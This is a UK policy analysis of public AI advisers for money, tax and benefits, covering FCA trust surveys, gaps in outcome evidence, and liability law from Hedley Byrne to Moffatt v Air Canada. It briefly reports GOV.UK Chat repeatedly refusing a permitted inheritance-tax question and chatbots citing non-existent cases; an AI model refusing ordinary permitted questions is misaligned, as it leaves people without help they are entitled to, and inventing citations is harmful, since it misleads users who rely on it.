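The research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, part of the evidence for the Mills Review. Of these, 26% considered tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice. Among those who already used AI for money matters, 57% did.

Of respondents who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly and 71% to give useful guidance, but only 27% trusted it to admit when it doesn't know something and 23% to avoid misleading them. Their doubts are fairly well founded, given how rarely the models in the CitizenQuery tests declined to answer.

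They have a much worse understanding of what happens after a mistake. The survey asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot and something went wrong. The correct answer was that they had no formal route to redress.

| Answer | All consumers | AI users | People who use AI for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: no formal route | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Wrong: at least one formal route | 21% | 24% | 41% |
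| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

People who use AI for help with money most need to know that they aren't protected when they do. But they are almost twice as likely as consumers in general to believe wrongly that they are, and half as likely to say they don't know. Using AI may have given them false confidence, or people who assume they are protected may be more willing to use it.

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a smaller survey, conducted on 24 July 2026, of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice went wrong. Although 86% understood that they should check an AI's sources, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on its output.

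The FCA has since asked the makers of general-purpose chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", EconoTimes reports. In the July survey, 73% already knew that AI can be inaccurate, so most respondents would learn nothing new from another warning about accuracy. But a disclaimer such as "You will not get compensation if this is wrong" would correct a mistake that about a third of them make.

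People report more caution in practice. Among those who had used AI when choosing financial products, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, had compared its output with other sources, and no more than a quarter had followed its suggestion. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have remembered being more careful than they were.

People might reasonably trust a government service more than a commercial chatbot, and assume that someone will put things right if it is wrong. Each error could then do more harm, so the service would have to be more accurate than its rivals just to avoid doing more harm overall.

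### Clients who believe the chatbot

Citizens Advice told the Mills Review that its advisers struggle with clients who don't believe them when their advice conflicts with a chatbot's. It said some clients have been harmed by acting on bad AI advice, and that it has seen chatbots cite legal cases that don't exist. It gave no figures, so it's unclear how often this happens. Advisers are also more likely to see people who got bad answers, since someone who got a good answer from a chatbot has less reason to visit.

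The problem could be worst with debt. In the FCA's April survey, nearly half of the small group of people who had sought debt advice in the past year had used AI to help. A person who follows a confident but wrong answer about which bill to pay first could lose their home.

In April 2026 the Money Advice Liaison Group, which brings together organisations that deal with debt, and the AI firm Wyser published a study, funded by the Money and Pensions Service, of generative AI in debt advice. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) reports that they found widespread vulnerability among clients and a gap in public trust, and concluded that the sector can't introduce self-service AI without strong safeguards. Wyser's chief executive saw the most value in cutting advisers' paperwork and in carefully designed self-service tools for the right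 clients at the right time.

The people who distrust AI are probably not the clients who believe chatbots over advisers. In the FCA's April survey, 24% said that nothing would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. Another 21% used AI regularly and trusted it to disclose gaps in its knowledge or avoid misleading them. A single campaign to raise trust wouldn't help the first group and would harm the second. A debt service could instead let people reach a human adviser from the start, and show its regular AI users where the chatbot is weakest.

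### What nobody has measured

None of these evaluations followed people far enough to find out whether a chatbot left them better off. The GOV.UK Chat pilots measured accuracy, answer rates, speed and satisfaction. LITRG, Full Fact and the CitizenQuery researchers judged the replies. Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded, but the patients were invented. The surveys recorded what people believe and say they do. Even the Pension Wise evaluators, who asked people months later what they had done, couldn't separate the effect of the service from differences between people who book and people who don't.

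Several outcomes would matter more to users than an accuracy score:

- whether they received benefits that they would otherwise have missed
- whether they paid the right tax and avoided penalties
- whether they fell for fewer scams
- whether they still thought, a year later, that they had made the right decision
- whether people with little money or poor English gained as much as everyone else

The evaluations also didn't compare neutral, paternalistic and user-directed advisers. Nobody has given the three types to similar people facing the same real decision and then looked at how their lives went. The evidence on accuracy applies to all three, because each has to give correct tax information, but it can't show which one a public body should choose.

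A randomised trial could start to fill these gaps. Suppose 50% of people who may qualify for a benefit would successfully claim it without help, and an adviser would raise this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group. If only half of those offered the adviser used it, the difference between the groups would halve, and each group would need about four times as many people, or roughly 6,200. That is a big trial, but GOV.UK Chat attracted more than 7,800 users in its first seven weeks without publicity.

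Finding out what happened to people afterwards would be harder. GOV.UK Chat users are told not to enter personal information, which is sensible for privacy but leaves researchers no simple way to connect a conversation with a later benefit claim or tax bill. They would have to recruit volunteers who agreed to that link before asking their first question, and include those who were offered the adviser but never used it.

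## Liability for wrong or harmful advice

Nobody knows how often public chatbots leave people worse off, but some users will lose money by following a chatbot's advice and will want the money back. Whether they get it depends on what went wrong, who runs the service and what kind of loss they suffered.

### Three kinds of complaint

A woman asks a public adviser about giving her rental flat to her sister, reads that no tax is due, and later gets a bill for £23,280. She complains that the adviser got the facts wrong.

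A man follows a recommendation to split his pension withdrawal over two tax years. He saves £1,946 in tax but has to borrow at 25% because his roof needs work before April. Every fact he was given is correct, but the recommendation is unsuitable for him.

Another user gets help with a withdrawal form and then sends the money to a fraudster. She complains that the adviser should have intervened.

| Complaint | Neutral adviser | Paternalistic adviser | User-directed adviser |
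|---|---|---|---|
| The facts were wrong | Exposed, including for omissions | Exposed | Exposed |
| The recommendation was unsuitable | Barely exposed, since it makes none | Exposed if it steers someone into the wrong choice | Most exposed |
| The adviser should have intervened | Slightly exposed | Most exposed, since it sets out to protect people | Exposed if it ignores clear signs of fraud |

English courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to protect a person from somebody else's wrongdoing. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a couple into sending £700,000 abroad. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question a clear instruction from the customer herself. A duty can arise, however, when someone has taken on the job of protecting the person. A user-directed adviser that fills in a form as asked therefore has some protection from liability,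 while a service that promises to look out for scams may create a duty that it then breaches. A paternalistic service can also face complaints for intervening, for example if it imposes a week's delay and someone loses a house purchase as a result.

### How negligent misstatement works

The main English rule on careless words that cost people money comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client then collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The judges held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care even without a contract. Broadly, a claimant has to show that:

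- the adviser assumed responsibility for the statement, which courts judge from the adviser's words and conduct
- the claimant relied on it, and it was reasonable to do so
- the adviser was careless
- relying on the statement caused a loss

A court tries to put claimants in the position they would have been in if the adviser had taken care. The woman's loss is therefore the tax bill if she would have kept the flat after careful advice, and nothing if she would have given it away anyway.

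People wrongly told that they qualify for a benefit can usually recover less in court than people wrongly told that they don't. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a pensioner that he will get £3,000 a year in Pension Credit. He was never entitled to that money, so he can claim only for what he lost by relying on it. But if the chatbot tells an eligible pensioner that he doesn't qualify, and he fails to apply as a result, he loses money he was entitled to.

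The agency in *Hedley Byrne* lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Disclaimers have since become weaker. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015, courts can disregard an unfair disclaimer, and both Acts treat government departments as businesses. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor had missed a serious defect in a modest house, and the House of Lords refused to let his firm rely on its disclaimer. The judges considered, among other things, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere and how difficult the surveyor's task was. But the buyer had paid for the survey, unlike users of a free public service.

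No English court has yet ruled authoritatively on a chatbot's careless answer, Wong notes in *Counsel*, a barristers' magazine. Wong expects courts to ask what the provider led people to think the chatbot could do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements don't bind courts, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports that liability is more likely where an organisation presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. GOV.UK Chat fits that description because it carries the government's own brand.

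### What Moffatt v Air Canada decided

The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought flights for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims after travel.

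Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages. (This was C$20 too little, because the tribunal made two mistakes in its addition.)

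The principle that operators are responsible for their chatbots carries over most easily to a public service. English law doesn't treat an AI system as a legal person either, so the system itself can't be held liable.

The rest of the tribunal's reasoning applies less well to GOV.UK Chat. The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Air Canada referred to terms that might have protected it but never produced them, whereas GOV.UK Chat tells users to check every answer. A claimant could reply that the people who most need the chatbot are the least able to check its answers, but a court might still hold that they had accepted responsibility for checking.

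### Why it is harder to rely on the state

An airline can sell a ticket at almost any price, so a tribunal can hold it to a mistaken discount. Tax and benefits officials have much less freedom, because Parliament decides what people owe and what they receive. If HMRC let the woman off £23,280, someone who made the same gift without asking a chatbot would still have to pay.

English law allows some exceptions under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. A court can hold a public body to a clear assurance if going back on it would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Practical Law's *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014) explains that taxpayers can normally expect only that HMRC will tax them according to statute, and that anyone who claims more has to prove it. HMRC's *ADML1200*, a page of its internal manual, takes the same starting point: advice that is wrong in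 law doesn't bind HMRC. Under HMRC's *ADML1300*, there is an exception only when all of these are true:

- the taxpayer made it plain that they wanted fully considered advice, and what it was for
- they gave all the relevant information
- the advice was clear and unqualified
- they acted on it
- they would suffer a real loss if HMRC now applied the law correctly
- applying the law correctly would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power

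The woman with the flat would probably fail several of these tests. She typed a question into an app without asking for considered advice, and the answer came with a reminder to check it. HMRC could also argue that another part of government runs the chatbot. Even a taxpayer who passes them is protected only for the past, because HMRC's *ADML2000* requires officials to correct the position as soon as possible.

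Published guidance doesn't necessarily bind HMRC either. Macfarlanes' *Relying on HMRC's guidance* describes how a company called Aozora claimed a tax relief that HMRC's own manual wrongly said was available. HMRC refused the claim, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. According to Tax Insider's *When HMRC gives wrong advice*, HMRC accepts that it must stand by wrong advice if people could reasonably expect to rely on it and changing position would be very unfair.

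People on Universal Credit may have to pay back money that officials assured them was theirs. According to *Dealing with UC overpayments* (Shaw, 2026), the DWP normally can't recover an overpayment of Pension Credit caused entirely by its own mistake, but it can always recover an overpayment of Universal Credit, provided it has worked out the amount correctly. The DWP's *Overpayments* justifies this by citing a duty to protect public funds.

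The most important case on this concerns K, a single mother who cares for two disabled sons. Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), by the charity that represented her, describes how the DWP paid K extra for a son who didn't qualify because of the type of apprenticeship he was doing. She had given officials all the details and repeatedly asked whether the payments were right, and they told her they were. Eighteen months later, the DWP asked her to repay £8,623.20. At today's maximum deduction for a single person aged 25 or over, £63.74 a month, that would have taken her more than 11 years.

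The High Court held in 2023 that recovering the money would breach K's legitimate expectation. It could do so because the law lets the DWP recover such overpayments but doesn't require it to. The DWP rarely waives them. In 2020–21 it recorded 337,000 Universal Credit overpayments that were its own fault, and waived about 10. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Twelfth sitting) Debate* (2025), an MP quoted research that found the DWP granted 26 waiver requests in 2022. Claimants can't ask an ordinary benefits tribunal to cancel the debt. The Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025) confirmed that they can appeal only against its size. To challenge the recovery itself they have to go to the High Court, which few do, and most would need a lawyer.

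K won because she had told officials everything and they had assured her about her own award. A chatbot user would struggle to do the same, because GOV.UK Chat asks users to leave out personal data and has no information about their awards. People on Pension Credit also generally have to report changes to the office that runs the benefit, as Shaw notes, so someone who tells only the chatbot that a partner has moved in may not realise that they haven't reported it.

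American law is harsher. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing it, but they gave him an out-of-date rule. He took extra work driving a school bus, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorised them, and Congress hadn't authorised a pension for someone who earned more than the limit, whatever officials had told him.

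### When GOV.UK Chat gets it wrong

The terms in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* also apply to GOV.UK Chat. Under them, the government provides the app "as is", doesn't guarantee that its information is accurate or complete, and accepts no liability for losses, including those caused by negligence. It also tells users to get professional advice before acting on the content, although many people use a free service because they can't afford a professional.

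Despite the exclusion, the government may still be liable for death or injury caused by negligence, for fraudulent misrepresentation, and for anything else the law doesn't let it exclude. A user who lost money could argue that the disclaimer is unfair, but couldn't be confident of winning. The service has no appeal process because, according to the Government Digital Service, the chatbot summarises guidance and makes no decisions.

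Which? concludes that users who make a tax mistake would still owe the tax and could also face a penalty. It thinks they are unlikely to overturn the penalty by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly displays reminders to check its answers. They can complain to the department and then, through their MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation but can't order it.

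### Where financial regulation stops

Regulated financial advisers must make sure a recommendation suits the client, and a client who disagrees can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Currently, general-purpose chatbots fall outside the Financial Conduct Authority's remit, but tools built to give financial advice probably fall within it.

Whether a firm needs authorisation depends on what it does, whatever technology it uses. Mills explains that authorisation is required if the firm carries out a specified activity "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. A free public service that sells nothing might not meet that test. It could then recommend a pension withdrawal without authorisation, but its users would have no suitability rule or financial ombudsman to protect them unless its founders provided those protections.

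Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The review would cover how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions and debt, and how the business test and the rules on advice apply to a conversation. The FCA could then leave the boundary as it is, change its guidance or ask the government to move the boundary. Mills also suggested seeking stronger powers over specific activities without requiring every AI company to get full authorisation.

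Since July, the FCA has mostly talked about explaining the boundary, partly through clearer disclaimers from chatbot makers, but disclaimers don't compensate anyone who loses money. Consumer law might sometimes provide a remedy, although Mills cites the Law Commission's view that the effectiveness of consumer law with AI needs more scrutiny.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

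Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, people can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive's introductory text rules out claims for purely financial loss. A pensioner in Dublin therefore has no claim under it if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she can't get a benefit, but she might have one if she is injured because a chatbot told her to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

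Even that claim could be difficult, because the same directive counts software as a product but not information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is faulty software or just bad information. A public body might also escape liability because the directive covers only commercial supply, though the company that sold it the model would find that harder to argue.

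The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also limits product liability to injury and damage to property.

### Whether liability makes advisers neutral

Liability gives a public body a reason to withhold recommendations that would help most people. Suppose 1,000 people in the position of the 58-year-old ask about withdrawing £40,000. 300 people who would have ignored the figures alone follow a recommendation to split the withdrawal, and they save £1,946 each, or £583,800 in all. Ten of the 300 turn out to need the money sooner and lose £5,000 each, which leaves users as a group £533,800 better off. But if those ten can claim compensation, the public body pays £50,000 and receives none of the savings, whereas it would pay nothing if it gave only the figures.

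The Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Richmond*, predicting that if the government had to stand by everything its staff said, it would give out less information, and that people who couldn't afford private advice would suffer most. The market for pension advice provides some evidence for this. Many British firms stopped advising on transfers out of guaranteed pensions after the British Steel scandal, partly because insurance became expensive. However, the FCA also banned most fees that depended on a transfer going ahead, so liability wasn't the only reason.

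Better evidence comes from American military hospitals, where some patients could sue for malpractice and others could not. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) found that the hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to them. Fear of lawsuits does seem to change what professionals do, but the effect there was modest.

Liability is also a poor explanation for GOV.UK Chat's caution. Which? asked it several times how to reduce inheritance tax, and it refused to answer each time, although GOV.UK has pages on the gifts and allowances that reduce the tax. The government had already disclaimed liability for nearly everything the chatbot might say. The ban on the chatbot giving advice and the fear of bad headlines are more likely causes, and both would remain even if nobody could sue.

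Debt advice shows that an adviser can be liable and still make recommendations. The Money and Pensions Service pays charities to tell people what to do about their debts, and dissatisfied clients can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Detailed rules on what counts as good debt advice probably help, because a charity that follows them and keeps records can defend itself.

Liability for failing to intervene pushes advisers towards paternalism. Since October 2024, British banks have normally had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The government also let banks hold suspicious payments for up to four working days. A bank that pays for missed scams has good reason to ask more questions and delay more payments. Uncertainty about who pays can have a similar effect. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports that Mills expects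 firms to want a person to confirm every step if they can't settle who is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes.

The effect of liability depends on which complaints it covers. Compensating users for unsuitable recommendations favours neutral advisers, while compensating them for missed scams favours paternalistic ones. Compensation for wrong facts, including misleading omissions, applies to all three designs, so it is the best place for a public service to start.

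### Possible remedies

**A no-fault scheme** would pay people who lost money through a wrong answer, without making them prove carelessness. It could be fairly cheap. Suppose a service answers a million questions, gets 9% of them wrong, and one wrong answer in 100 costs the user £500. The scheme would pay out £450,000, or 45p a question. A few losses the size of the £23,280 tax bill would raise that, so the scheme might need a cap. It suits factual errors, because an assessor can compare the answer with the law, but it is a poor fit for recommendations, because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether a recommendation was sensible.

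**An ombudsman** could judge those cases and decide whether the adviser should have spotted a scam, but its usefulness would depend on its powers. The Financial Ombudsman Service can make a firm pay, while the Parliamentary Ombudsman needs the government's agreement. In 2024, the Parliamentary Ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the DWP had told too late about changes to their State Pension age. Ministers accepted that the DWP had been slow but refused to pay. The DWP also has an Independent Case Examiner, who upholds more than half of complaints against it, but Shaw warns that an upheld complaint doesn't necessarily cancel an overpayment. A public adviser should therefore agree in advance to follow its ombudsman's decisions.

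**Saved transcripts** would help with any claim, because people have to prove what the chatbot told them. The law firm A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes about AI. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat users can see their history for 90 days. The Government Digital Service deletes the records after 12 months, which is too soon, since K learned of her debt after 18 months and HMRC can normally reopen a tax bill for four years. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) suggests clearing old chats to get more accurate answers, but this removes the user's own access to them.

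The government may share records to prevent fraud, so keeping every conversation for years might stop people from asking about changes they were afraid to report. It would be better to let users download a dated copy, digitally signed by the service, so that nobody could dispute or alter it. Until then, users will have to rely on screenshots, as LITRG advises.

**A promise to honour the chatbot's answer** would be the most generous remedy, but Parliament would probably have to authorise it, and it would encourage people to keep asking until they got a wrong answer that suited them. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, someone who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Two people who gave away identical flats would also pay different amounts of tax if only one of them had been given a wrong answer.

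A narrower promise would avoid most of these problems. The woman with the flat would still owe the £23,280, but HMRC would charge no penalty or interest and would give her time to pay, provided she had asked an honest question and acted on the reply. American law already cancels penalties caused by the tax authority's wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information. For Universal Credit, the DWP could go further and waive overpayments caused by a saved answer, because it already has the discretion to do so.
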